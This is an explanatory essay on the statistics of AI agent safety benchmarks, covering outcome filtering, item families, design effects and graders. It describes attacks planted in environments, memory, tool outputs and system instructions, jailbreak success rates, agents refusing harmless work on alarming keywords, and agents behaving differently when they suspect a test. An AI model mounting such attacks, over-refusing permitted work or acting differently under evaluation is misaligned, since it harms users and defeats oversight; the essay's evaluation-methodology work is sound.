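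Human experts audited every task that Liu and colleagues kept. They checked that the skill contained a genuine hazard of the right type, that the request sounded natural, that the agent could do the job safely, and that the sandbox would record enough evidence to judge the run. This is much more thorough than SeClaw's spot checks, though Liu and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed or what they rejected.

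### Adding a risk to an existing task

A third approach starts with tasks that already run. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took 100 tasks from each of three areas of VitaBench, a simulator of food delivery, in-store services and online travel booking. GPT-4.1 then modified them to tempt the agent into breaking a safety rule. The temptation could appear in the user's instructions, the environment, the agent's memory, a tool's output or the agent's system instructions. In one task, a user with a mango allergy orders a birthday cake. The modified version adds a shop whose cake contains mango, with a product tag claiming that a special technique has made the allergens harmless.

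Because the simulator and the ordinary job already exist, the generator has less to create, which leaves fewer places for errors. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) similarly adds attacks to 47 existing tasks whose workflows can accommodate them naturally. But modifying a sound task can still make it invalid, and a benchmark built on an existing simulator inherits its limits. Tests in three kinds of consumer service provide little evidence about how an agent treats a company's records.

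Risky-Bench relied mainly on human review to filter its tasks. One annotator screened the candidates, then a second audited them and removed more. They checked whether the risk matched the safety rule and fitted the scenario, whether GPT-4.1 had used the intended method, and whether the text was clear. About 80% to 90% of candidates passed, and Zheng and colleagues kept 750 after balancing the rules. Annotators also reviewed the automatic verdicts on about 1,750 of the later runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

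Annotators were told to judge how a task was constructed and ignore how hard it would be for an agent. This avoids selecting tasks because models fail them. But it also means the review could establish only whether a risk was relevant and plausible, not whether an agent would encounter it. The generator makes the planted shop match the user's wishes so that the agent will encounter the risk, but an agent that picks a different shop is still counted as safe.

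Exposure may therefore explain part of the difference between attack types. On the delivery tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 was unsafe in 6% of cases when the risk was in the environment and in 44% when it was in the system instructions. An agent always receives its system instructions, but it may never look at a particular shop. Altered system instructions are also a more powerful attack, and the two rates alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

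Reviewers can also select for difficulty without running the tasks. In *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), experts examined every draft case that a group of language models produced. They checked the simulated tools and scoring criteria, returned faulty cases with comments, and removed scenarios they considered too simple. If "too simple" means that any agent would act safely, the experts are predicting results, and removing those scenarios can raise the unsafe rate just as a filter based on real runs can.

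### Filtering by outcome

SeClaw explicitly filters tasks by their results, treating a task as ineffective if every pilot model handles it safely. For example, suppose a generator produces 100 sound tasks, all of which expose the agent to a real risk. Every model always handles 60 of them safely. Three pilot models each have an independent 50% chance of failing each of the other 40. A pilot model therefore fails 20 tasks on average, so its true unsafe rate is 20%.

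The developer runs each of the three pilot models once on each task and drops every task that all three pass. This removes the 60 easy tasks. The chance that all three pass any one of the other 40 is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so the filter removes about five more and leaves 35. One failure is enough to keep a task, so the filter removes none of the pilot models' failures. Each pilot model therefore has about 20 failures in 35 tasks, or 57%. A new model that is exactly as safe fails 50% of the 35.

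| | All 100 tasks | The 35 tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot models, original runs | 20% | 57% |
| Pilot models, run again | 20% | 50% |
| New model, equally safe | 20% | 50% |

Filtering distorts the results in two ways. Removing the 60 easy tasks would raise every model's failure rate from 20% to 50%. The further rise to 57% affects only the pilot models, because the developer counts the same chance failures that decided which tasks to keep. Running the pilot models again removes the second distortion but not the first. Without the rerun, a company could compare a new model with the pilot models and announce a seven-point improvement in safety that doesn't exist.

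Rare failures make the second distortion worse. If the pilot models fail the 40 harder tasks only 10% of the time, the true failure rate is 4%. The filter then keeps about 11 of those tasks and discards about 29, though all these models sometimes fail on the discarded tasks too. On the tasks it keeps, the pilots fail 37% of the time on average, while an equally safe new model fails 10% of the time.

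A new model may also have different weaknesses from the pilots. Suppose it always fails ten of the 60 tasks that the pilots never fail, and handles all the others safely. Its unsafe rate is 10% on the full set but zero on the filtered set. The filter has removed every task that the model fails, which is a case of construct underrepresentation.

SeClaw's overall score would also reflect the filtering. It combines the unsafe rate P with C, the share of predefined security targets that the agent compromises at least once:

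F = 2CP / (C + P).

If a pilot model in the example reaches every target, C is 1, and F rises from 0.33 on all the tasks to 0.73 on those that remain. Readers can't tell from the score alone that the difference comes from the choice of tasks.

### Why developers filter anyway

A task that no model fails is suspect because the agents may never have encountered the risk, perhaps because the planted comment was in a file that none of them opened. Song and colleagues give this reason for the rule. Such a task adds an automatic pass to every model's record and makes them all look safer than they are. It also costs money to run without distinguishing between the models, and developers of educational tests often drop items that everyone passes for the same reason.

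Those arguments are stronger for ranking models than for measuring how often an agent acts unsafely. Dropping a task doesn't change the ranking if the developer is right that every future model will pass it. But the rate of unsafe behavior should include passed tasks in its denominator, because a safe result on a task with a real hazard is evidence of safety.

A few safe runs are also weak evidence that a task is harmless. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of leading models five times on each of 110 office tasks in which an innocent request left room for harm. The configurations completed between 9.1% and 72.7% of the tasks safely all five times. Suppose three models each act unsafely on a task one time in five. If a developer runs each model once and discards the task when all three act safely, the probability of discarding it is 0.8³, or about 51%.

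Outcome filters can also shift scores in the opposite direction. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 3,350 harmful medical questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused, treating refusal as a sign that a question was harmful. But this filter can't distinguish a harmless question from a harmful one that most models wrongly answer. *Drift-Bench* (2026) similarly keeps only tasks that at least two of three reference models solved. This is reasonable evidence that the tasks are solvable, but it makes the set easier for models that resemble the reference models.

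*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that using a stronger model to filter out examples from language-understanding tests lowered the scores of every model tested. The filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. On two of the datasets, most scores fell between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change the ranking. The same selection problem applies to safety tests, though the paper did not study them.

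Developers can at least disclose how they filter tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a capability benchmark, started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too well on them to be told apart. Its developers kept the hardest groups of tasks and named the three models they used to choose them. They had already removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for missing information. They did this for practical reasons, but these are the tasks in which an agent has to show restraint. A safety benchmark that took its tasks from such a set would be missing them before any safety review began.

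### When failure is the goal of the search

SeClaw can also send an ineffective task back for repair, repeating the cycle until the results of the normal round are acceptable. It may therefore keep revising a sound task that every model passes until some model fails it.

The precedent is *AutoBencher*, a 2024 system that searches for difficult questions (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 proposed topics and wrote a small set of questions on each. A second model answered them, and GPT-4 used its scores to propose topics that might be harder. For capability tests, the search favored topics that were difficult, separated the models' scores and produced unfamiliar rankings, and it considered only important topics. In history and science, for example, a topic had to have a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

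The safety version had a simpler objective. It chose the description of a dataset, c, to

maximize ASR(c), subject to c being harmful,

where ASR, the attack success rate, is one minus the average rate at which the models refuse the questions. The search ran for ten rounds with ten topics in each. The resulting questions had an attack success rate of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for HarmBench and 0.08 for XSTest, two sets written by people. Human raters judged 98.4% of AutoBencher's safety questions to be harmful.

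The search did find weaknesses. All the models except Claude 3 answered questions that disguised a plan for causing harm as curiosity about a past disaster, and the 98.4% rating makes it unlikely that the search succeeded by drifting into harmless questions. But because the search was designed to increase the 0.38 figure, that figure is weak evidence of how often models answer harmful requests from ordinary users. The safety version also had no equivalent of the Wikipedia threshold to keep its topics close to what people ask.

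In the capability experiments, when Li, Kaiyom and colleagues removed the feedback and just asked GPT-4 for difficult topics, the best model's error rate fell from 44% to 26% in history and from 48% to 14% in science. Both versions still chose the final topics by their results, so these differences reflect only part of the effect of selection. A search of this kind can support the claim that a model is unsafe on certain tasks, but estimating how often it is unsafe requires tasks that the developer chose without looking at the failures.

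### Checking exposure directly

SeClaw's filter addresses the concern that a task may never expose the agent to the risk. Developers can check for this without relying on whether any model failed. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, requires reference runs of the tasks before the models used for calibration attempt them. If a task can be completed safely, one run must cause the harm, one must complete the task safely, and one must leave it unfinished without causing harm. If it can't be completed safely, the runs must show the harm and an appropriate stop. The safety choice must also be on the task's main path, so that an agent doing the task will encounter it.

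For the account review, the agent would send the whole file in one reference run, remove page six first in another, and stop before sending anything in a third. If the grader labels all three correctly, the developer knows that the leak is possible, that the agent can avoid it, and that the grader can recognize both outcomes. SeClaw's single reference run shows only that the agent can avoid the leak. A task that passes all three checks should stay in the benchmark even if every pilot model handles it safely.

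If 25 faulty tasks are added to the earlier 100, each with its hazard in a file that no agent needs to open, every model passes them and the unsafe rate falls from 20% to 16%. The outcome filter removes all 25 but also about 65 sound tasks, which raises the rate on the remaining tasks to 50% or more. A check for exposure to the hazard removes only the 25 faulty tasks and restores the rate to 20%.

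Developers who still want a short, difficult set can publish it alongside the full one. They should report the unsafe rate before and after filtering, name the pilot models and the number of runs, and rerun those models on the tasks they keep. Readers could then use the full set's 20% rate to judge how often the agent is unsafe across the generated tasks, and the filtered set's 50% rate to compare models on the harder ones.

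The reference runs show that a task can expose an agent to the risk being tested, but a particular agent may still take another route. Dropping every run in which the agent never opened the file would remove runs where it couldn't find the file, along with runs where it saw "customer bank details" in the file name and cautiously asked the manager first. The developer therefore needs to record why the agent didn't open the file.

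## How many independent tests are there in a thousand variants?

A benchmark can pass every check on its individual tasks and still contain much less evidence than its size suggests. If an agent emails the bank details to a contractor called Maria, it will probably email them to a contractor called Jonas too, so the second run adds little to the first. The second run adds more if the variants differ more in their effect on the agent. Psychometricians model those differences, and survey statisticians have a formula for converting a number of similar tasks into an equivalent number of independent ones.

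### Difficulty within a family

The simplest model in item response theory is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It is the earlier formula for capability without the sharpness a, so items differ only in difficulty:

P = σ(θ − b).

A person whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of getting it right.

The formula also describes unsafe behavior if the letters change meaning. P becomes the probability that an agent acts unsafely once it reaches the decision point, θ the strength of its tendency to do so, and b the task's resistance, which is the level of that tendency at which an agent acts unsafely half the time. For example, b is low when the contractor offers a plausible excuse for wanting the bank details and high when page six carries a "do not share" banner.

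Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, extend this kind of model to item families. In its simplest form, their extension splits each item's difficulty into two parts:

b = μ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, τ²).

Here μ is the family's average difficulty, and ε is how far one item departs from it. In the model, ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the within-family variance. The radicals determine μ through a weighted sum like Embretson's, and the incidentals produce the spread around it. If the incidentals had no effect, τ² would be zero.

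The full model also lets items differ in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, and it can give each family its own variance. That takes a lot of data. Geerlings and colleagues applied the model to a picture-analogy test that 1,350 children had taken. Each of the 11 families had only three items, so they estimated one variance for all the families.

The spread affects how often rare failures occur. Suppose an agent's tendency to leak is 3 units below the family's average resistance. On a typical variant, it leaks 4.7% of the time. If τ is 1, its average leak rate across the family is 6.9%, because the more tempting variants add more leaks than the more resistant ones remove. A developer who measured only the typical variant would underestimate the family's leak rate by about a third. *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions*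 (Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson, 2003) does this averaging with a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer to an item drawn at random from the family.

### Identical, unrelated or related siblings

Calibrating an item means estimating its difficulty and any other values the statistical model needs. Olsen, Olsen and Smith (2010), in *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item/Task Model Data*, describe three ways to do this for generated items.

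The identical siblings model gives every item in a family the same values. Bejar and colleagues used it in their GRE experiment, assigning each new item the values of its original. The model takes little work to apply, but if the siblings differ, the resulting scores are biased or look more precise than they are.

The unrelated siblings model calibrates each item separately, as if the template did not exist. This lets items have different values, but it loses the savings that motivated the template and can't predict anything about an untried variant.

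The related siblings model, the hierarchical one above, estimates each item's difficulty from the item's own results and those of its siblings.

Suppose the account-review family has an average unsafe rate of 30%, and the agent leaks in 6 of 10 runs on one variant. The estimate of that variant's true rate is 30% under the identical siblings model, 60% under the unrelated siblings model, and somewhere in between under the related siblings model. If true rates in the family have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their variance is 0.01, while the chance variance of a rate based on ten runs is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10 = 0.021. The related siblings model therefore gives the variant's own result a weight of 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.021), or about a third, which makes the estimate about 40%. With a hundred runs, the weight would rise to about 83%.

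Once the developer knows μ and τ² well, they don't need to calibrate each new variant. Geerlings and colleagues suggest treating it as another draw from the family's known distribution.

### What it costs to ignore the differences

Studies of school and university tests mostly find that the loss of accuracy is small. Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan (2002), in *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning Within Antonym and Analogy Variant Families*, found that variants of verbal questions in the GRE had very similar difficulties. In their simulations, scoring people from information about the family alone was less than 10% less precise than scoring them with each item's true values. Glas and van der Linden (2003) found very small bias in their simulations.

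Olsen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sandene and colleagues with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren. Three groups of more than 900 eighth-graders took forms that shared some identical items and had isomorphs in other positions. Between pairs of forms, the difficulties of the identical items correlated at 0.97 to 1.00, and those of the isomorphs at 0.80 to 0.98. The isomorphs varied more than chance would explain, but Sandene and colleagues concluded that the variation would have no statistically significant effect on the reported scores.

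A rough calculation shows why the effect can be so small. Suppose a student answers 20 questions from 20 families, all close to the student's level. Chance in the answers alone gives a standard error of about 0.45 on the log-odds scale. If τ is 0.5, the unknown differences between siblings raise it to only 0.46, because they are small compared with the chance variation and largely cancel out across 20 families.

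That reassurance does not apply to agents. A tester can run an agent on each of the 20 tasks a hundred times, which reduces the error due to luck to about 0.045. Differences between siblings still contribute 0.11, because rerunning a variant doesn't change its difficulty. The total error is about 0.12, so a tester who assumed that siblings were equally difficult would understate the error by a factor of 2.7.

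Agent tasks may also vary more than the items in these studies. In *Automated Item Generation*, Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023) turned 50 questions for final-year medical students into templates and generated four supposedly equivalent variants of each. Each of 2,218 students at 12 British medical schools took one of the four resulting exam papers. After removing four faulty questions, the researchers found that 21 of the remaining 46 templates had variants whose share of correct answers differed by at least 15 percentage points.

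Some of the details that changed the difficulty look trivial. In a question about which test would confirm a chronic lung disease, students did worse when the patient had lost 2 kg than when the patient's weight was steady, and more of them chose the scan used for suspected cancer. The share of correct answers ranged from 30% to 60% across the four variants of a kidney-stone question. Expert panels estimated that a barely competent student would score between 52% and 60% on the same variants. The researchers could find no clear cause for the differences in 7 of the 21 templates.

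Each school took only one paper, and average scores on the papers ranged from 55% to 65%, so some of these gaps may come from differences between schools. Even so, a medical case history is closer to an agent task than a short math problem is, because case histories and agent tasks both contain many details that the writer considers background but the reader may take as clues.

Developers can add known effects of this kind to the model. In simulations, *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* (Yan, 2023) found that including the effects of incidentals made ability estimates more accurate, especially when the items in a family varied widely in difficulty. For the account review, developers would estimate how much the leak rate changes when the customer becomes a patient, instead of leaving that change in ε.

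### Why small and large differences are both a problem

A small within-family variance suits a developer who wants interchangeable tasks, but it also means the hundredth variant will almost always give the same result as the first. With a large variance, each variant adds new information, but some of it is about features that were supposed to be irrelevant.

How a developer should respond to a large variance depends on the feature that produces it. Suppose the agent leaks less often when a patient replaces the customer in the task. This may be a real fact about its discretion, since medical details are more sensitive, and the developer could reclassify the type of data as a radical and test it properly. If the leak rate changes when the file is called "review_final" instead of "review_Q3", the difference is construct-irrelevant variance, though τ² may be the same in both cases.

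Sinharay and Johnson (2005), in *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, propose statistical diagnostics for how far items from one template are isomorphic. Once a diagnostic has flagged a template, someone has to read its variants. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty in automatic item generation* (2019) suggests that this can be manageable. In that study, most templates for college problems showed no significant variation in difficulty, and the cause was usually easy to see in those that did. Sometimes a changed value had created a different physical situation, such as a force pointing up instead of down. The medical questions show that the cause isn't always so obvious.

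Chance can also look like a difference between variants. Suppose an agent is run once on each of ten variants and leaks in three. Those three variants may always cause a leak and the other seven never, or all ten may cause one 30% of the time. Running the same ten variants again would distinguish these cases.

The within-family correlation, ρ, summarizes how alike the results in a family are:

ρ = ω² / (ω² + τ² + ν).

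Here ω² is the variance of the average unsafe rate between families, τ² is now the variance of the unsafe rate among variants of one family, and ν is the chance variance from one run to the next. With an overall unsafe rate of 30%, plausible values might be 0.05, 0.01 and 0.15, which give a ρ of 0.24. If the tester averages many runs of each task, ν almost disappears and ρ rises to 0.83 for the same tasks, because chance no longer hides how similar the variants of one family are.

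### Counting the independent tasks

If tasks come in families of m, and the results of any two siblings have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. The 1 represents a task's own variance, and the other term represents its covariance with its m − 1 siblings. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would measure the average with the same precision.

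A thousand variants of one base task, with ρ = 0.5, have a design effect of 500.5, so they are equivalent to about two independent tasks. A million variants would also count as about two, because a family of variants can never count as more than 1/ρ independent tasks. If the thousand tasks came from 100 families of ten, they would count as about 182.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated how grouping related questions affects the standard error on several capability tests, using results from Anthropic's models. MGSM, a math test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages,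 the ratio was 3.05, which implies a ρ of about 0.54 if every passage has the same number of questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the implied ρ is only about 0.1. Families of agent safety tasks could fall anywhere in this range or outside it, so the values of 0.5 and 0.2 below are illustrations.

In *RAS-Eval*, Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025) expanded 80 base cases into 3,802 attack tasks, an average of 47.5 per case. In one base case, a user asks a calendar agent whether an hour is free. They wrote one group of direct attacks and one group of indirect attacks for each of 29 tools, then combined the groups that applied to each case's tools. A case that uses n different tools can produce up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attack tasks, which is 3 for one tool and 63 for three. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 24.3 and the 3,802 tasks provide as much information as about 157 independent tasks. If ρ is 0.2, they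 provide as much as about 369.

Fu and colleagues ran the attack tasks on one model, GLM4-Flash, and reported an attack success rate of 85.65%. The 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points if the tasks were independent, and 5.5 points with 157 effective tasks. Even with the wider margin, the attacks succeed most of the time, but a second model with an attack success rate of 82% would no longer be clearly safer.

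Even 157 may be too high, because the formula assumes families of equal size. Suppose half of the 80 families had 3 tasks each and the other half had 92 each. The total would hardly change, but at a ρ of 0.5 the tasks would be equivalent to only about 84 independent tasks, because the large families would dominate the average. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, would raise this to about 137, but it would also change what the score measures, because every base case would count equally.

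The families in RAS-Eval also overlap, because base cases that use the same tool draw on the same attack text. An agent that recognizes the attack in one case may recognize it in another.

A later version of RAS-Eval uses 200 newly generated base tasks and adds three types of attack to each, for 600 attack tasks. (Another 200 attack tasks reuse material from a different benchmark.) At a ρ of 0.5, the 600 count as 300 independent tasks, almost twice as many as the earlier 3,802 did, because the number of base tasks matters much more than the number of variants.

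*AgentHarm* (2024), which tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests, has smaller families, with four versions of each of its 110 base behaviors, or 440 tasks in total. According to *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which adapts 44 of these scenarios for its own tests, the instructions in each version are either detailed or concise, and either include or omit a hint about which tools to use. The 440 tasks are equivalent to 176 independent tasks if ρ is 0.5 and 275 if it is 0.2. At 0.5, AgentHarm therefore provides more independent evidence than RAS-Eval with about an eighth as many tasks.

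Variants are still useful for measuring the effect of a feature. AgentHarm's versions differ in planned ways, so a developer can compare the same scenario with and without the hint. A high ρ helps here because anything peculiar to the scenario affects both versions and cancels out in the comparison.

The formula can also tell a developer when to stop writing variants. If a new base task costs C, each variant costs c, and the developer wants the most precise average for a fixed budget, the best family size is

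m = √( (C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ).

If it costs $200 to write and check a base task and $10 to generate, check and run a variant, the best family size is four or five variants at a ρ of 0.5 and about nine at 0.2. Machine generation makes the variant cost c very small, which favors larger families, but the best size grows only with the square root of the ratio of base-task cost to variant cost, so making variants a hundred times cheaper would make the best family ten times larger. A generator that also made good base tasks cheaper would reduce the best size again.

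### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, a tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and analyze the differences. Miller recommends this because models tend to do badly on the same questions, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. The relevant ρ is then the correlation between the differences within a family, which can't be determined from the correlation between either model's own scores.

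Suppose model B is slightly more careful than model A in every situation. Which variants A fails and B passes is then a matter of chance, so the differences between their scores are almost uncorrelated within a family. Suppose instead that B has learned to read attachments to the end but is otherwise no more careful than A. B then does better on all four versions of the account review but no better on any version of a task without attachments, so the differences within each family are correlated. Each model's own scores could have a ρ of 0.5 in either case.

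Miller gives a standard error that takes this into account. Let d be A's score minus B's on one task, d̄ the average difference and n the number of tasks. Then

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over families of (Σ over the family's tasks of (d − d̄))² ).

The formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring the total, so deviations with the same sign increase the standard error, while those with opposite signs partly cancel.

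Suppose a benchmark, like AgentHarm, has 440 tasks in 110 families. Model A is unsafe on 30% of the tasks and model B on 24%, and their results differ on a quarter of the tasks. The table shows the 95% interval for the six-point gap.

| Correlation of the differences | Effective number of tasks | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks treated as independent) | 440 | 1.4 to 10.6 points |
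| 0.1 | 338 | 0.7 to 11.3 points |
| 0.5 | 176 | −1.3 to 13.3 points |

At a correlation of 0.5 the interval includes zero, so the data no longer show that B is safer, even on this benchmark. Because the two unsafe rates are the same in every row, a reader who has only those rates can't tell which row applies. The developer has to publish the result for each task, labeled with the task's family.

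### Resampling whole families

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without a special formula. An ordinary bootstrap draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. It computes the score, repeats the process thousands of times and measures uncertainty by the spread of the scores. If the tasks come in families, the interval is too narrow because this method treats siblings as independent evidence.

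The remedy is to draw families instead. For the example above, the tester draws 110 families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all four versions of each, along with both models' results. The tester then computes the gap between the models, repeats the draw and the calculation perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. The tester also keeps repeated runs of a task together.

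*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a bootstrap of this kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for questions with several paraphrases, resampling whole questions. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. That estimate covers evaluations in general, not only those with families of variants.

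Some agent-safety results use confidence intervals that don't account for families of similar tasks. Li and colleagues, for example, put 95% Wilson intervals around the scores in their comparison of twelve models. A Wilson interval is a standard choice for a proportion, but it treats each task as independent, so it is too narrow when a benchmark contains such families.

Another approach is to fit a model that gives each family its own random effect, much like μ in the item-family model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this agrees with Miller's formula when every family has the same internal correlation. If some families are much more repetitive than others, the model's single value for that correlation is an average, while Miller's formula uses the actual pattern in the data. The paper suggests comparing the two as a check.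 This would be sensible for RAS-Eval, where a family with 3 attacks and one with 63 are unlikely to be equally repetitive.

Both the bootstrap and Miller's formula need a reasonable number of families. Ten families give a poor estimate of how much scenarios vary, so the intervals tend to be too narrow, however many variants each family has. The families also have to be independent. In RAS-Eval, resampling the 80 base cases would still treat two cases with the same attack text as separate evidence. A more cautious tester would also group the tasks by tool and report the wider of the two intervals.

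The same difficulty arises when one language model writes all the base tasks. Patterns in its writing, such as always putting the private data in an attachment, may recur in every family. Resampling the families then shows how much the score might change with other scenarios from the same generator. To measure how much the score depends on the generator, researchers need tasks from a different source.

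## When does a task measure something other than safety?

An unsafe rate from thousands of independent tasks can be precise and still reflect something other than safety. In the account review, the account number may be missing from the outbox because the agent removed page six, because the mail server crashed, or because the agent refused the whole job when it saw the word "bank".

Construct-irrelevant difficulty, such as a crashed server, is easier to miss in a safety test than in a capability test. It lowers capability scores, so developers tend to discover it when a strong agent fails an easy task. But it often produces a pass in a safety test, so developers have no reason to investigate.

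### What else moves the unsafe rate

An agent may be too weak to reach the decision point, which usually lowers its unsafe rate. Some scoring rules guarantee this. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) counts every run with a malformed tool call as safe, because the call never reaches the environment. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, an agent that takes no action gets a perfect safety score and almost no credit for helpfulness. A newer model can then look less safe than its predecessor only because it gets further through the task. Occasionally, weakness makes an agent less safe. For example, an agent that can attach a file but can't work out how to delete a page that shouldn't be shared may send the whole file.

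Some tasks cannot be completed safely. For example, an agent with no tool for editing a review can only send all of it or stop. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compares tasks with and without a safe route to what the user wants. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of the cases with a safe route and in 26.8% to 40.0% of those without one. All 20 models in the study acted unsafely more often when there was no safe route, and the gap persisted on 408 matched pairs of tasks.

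A higher unsafe rate on tasks without a safe route is a real finding if the developer meant to test whether the agent stops. But a generator can also remove the safe route by accident, and *V³AST-Bench* treats an accidentally broken environment as a defect in the task, not as a test of stopping. Even when every missing route is intentional, the overall unsafe rate depends on the share of tasks that lack one. For example, if an agent is unsafe in 6% of tasks with a safe route and 33% of tasks without one, its overall rate is about 11% when a fifth of the tasks lack a safe route and about 28% when four-fifths do.

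Ambiguous instructions can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe behavior. Suppose the manager writes "send the review to everyone on the project", and the contractor is on the project. One agent follows the obvious reading, and the grader records a leak. Another asks which version to send, gives up because the simulated manager has no scripted answer, and is recorded as safe. A grader may also enforce a rule that the instructions never state. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the earlier version after a search for this and other defects.

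Broken environments mostly lower the unsafe rate. When Zhu and colleagues compiled their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, they found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, no longer worked because the live websites they relied on had changed. Many graders looked for page elements that had moved. These faults lowered one leading agent's success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. A safety grader that watched for a click on a harmful button would likewise miss the click once the button moved, but this would make the agent look safer. The unsafe rate rises only if the fault blocks the safe route and leaves the harmful one open, for example if the tool for deleting pages crashes while the mail server still works.

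A faulty grader can err in either direction even when the environment works. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if the database didn't run it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. In a test that counts a successful attack as unsafe, the same mistake would inflate the measured rate of unsafe behavior.

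False alarms do the most damage when unsafe behavior is rare. If p is the true unsafe rate, m the share of unsafe runs that the grader misses and f the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags, then

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the grader misses 10% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. An agent that acts unsafely in 5% of runs gets an observed rate of 9.25%, and an agent that does so in 1% of runs gets 5.85%. The first agent acts unsafely five times as often as the second, but its observed rate is only about 1.6 times as high.

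Finally, an agent may react to alarming words and not to the harm itself. If it refuses whenever a request mentions passwords or leaks, it will have a low unsafe rate on tasks that sound dangerous, and that rate will be too optimistic about dangerous tasks that sound routine. It will also refuse harmless work. (Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is a separate problem.)

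### Splitting the unsafe rate in two

If an agent can only act unsafely at the decision point, its unsafe rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(unsafe) = P(reaches the decision point) × P(unsafe, given that it gets there).

Suppose agent A reaches the decision point in 40% of runs and acts unsafely in half of those, so its overall unsafe rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Agent B reaches it in 90% of runs and acts unsafely in a quarter of those, so its rate is 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%. A looks slightly safer overall, but it is twice as likely to act unsafely once it reaches the decision point. If an update made A better at finding files, so that it reached the decision point as often as B, and changed nothing else, its unsafe rate would rise to 45%. Measuring the unsafe rate at the decision point can also reveal differences that are hard to detect in the overall rate. With 100 independent runs of each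 agent, the overall gap of 2.5 points is well within the range expected by chance, while the 25-point gap at the decision point is not.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate phones. It tests them at the moment when the next action is either safe or unsafe, and records whether they act safely, act unsafely, or fail to do anything useful. The failures tracked general skill at using phones fairly closely and became more common when the agents lost access to the screen image. General skill did not reliably predict whether an agent made the safe choice. This is good evidence that the two parts of the unsafe rate are different quantities.

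It also helps explain why the relation between capability and safety scores changes from test to test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares about 20 models and found that capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success in customer-service tasks, but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its correlation with safety in tests of agentic misalignment was −0.44, meaning that more capable models tended to score as less safe. They may be more willing to misbehave, or the weaker models may have been unable to carry the misbehavior out. Arrival rates could distinguish between these explanations, which the overall scores can't do.

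Dividing by the number of runs that reach the decision point can also distort comparisons between agents, because different agents may reach it in different tasks. Suppose half the tasks put the review in an open folder, with the bank details on page 6. The other half put it on a hard-to-use server, in a long file with the details on page 60. Any agent that reaches the decision point leaks the details in 10% of the first kind of task and 60% of the second. Agent B always reaches it, so its unsafe rate there is 35%. Agent A can't use the server, so it reaches the decision point only in the first kind of task and its rate is 10%. B's rate is 3.5 times A's, even though both agents leak equally often once they reach the decision point in the same kind of task.

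A tester can correct for this by comparing the agents only on tasks where both often reach the decision point. In the example, this gives 10% for each agent but leaves out the server tasks. Alternatively, the tester can start every run at the decision point, with the file already open and the draft email on screen. Every agent then faces the same choice, but it didn't take the steps leading up to it, and an agent that would have asked the manager a question ten steps earlier can no longer do so.

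### How common the faults are

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports major issues in 25.7% of them. Safety and alignment had the highest share of any field, at 42.2%, compared with 13.2% for mathematics and 14.1% for coding. Fields with complicated environments and subtle grading had the highest rates, probably because they leave more room for unstated assumptions. But this was a static audit by an automated system, so some of the issues may never affect a run.

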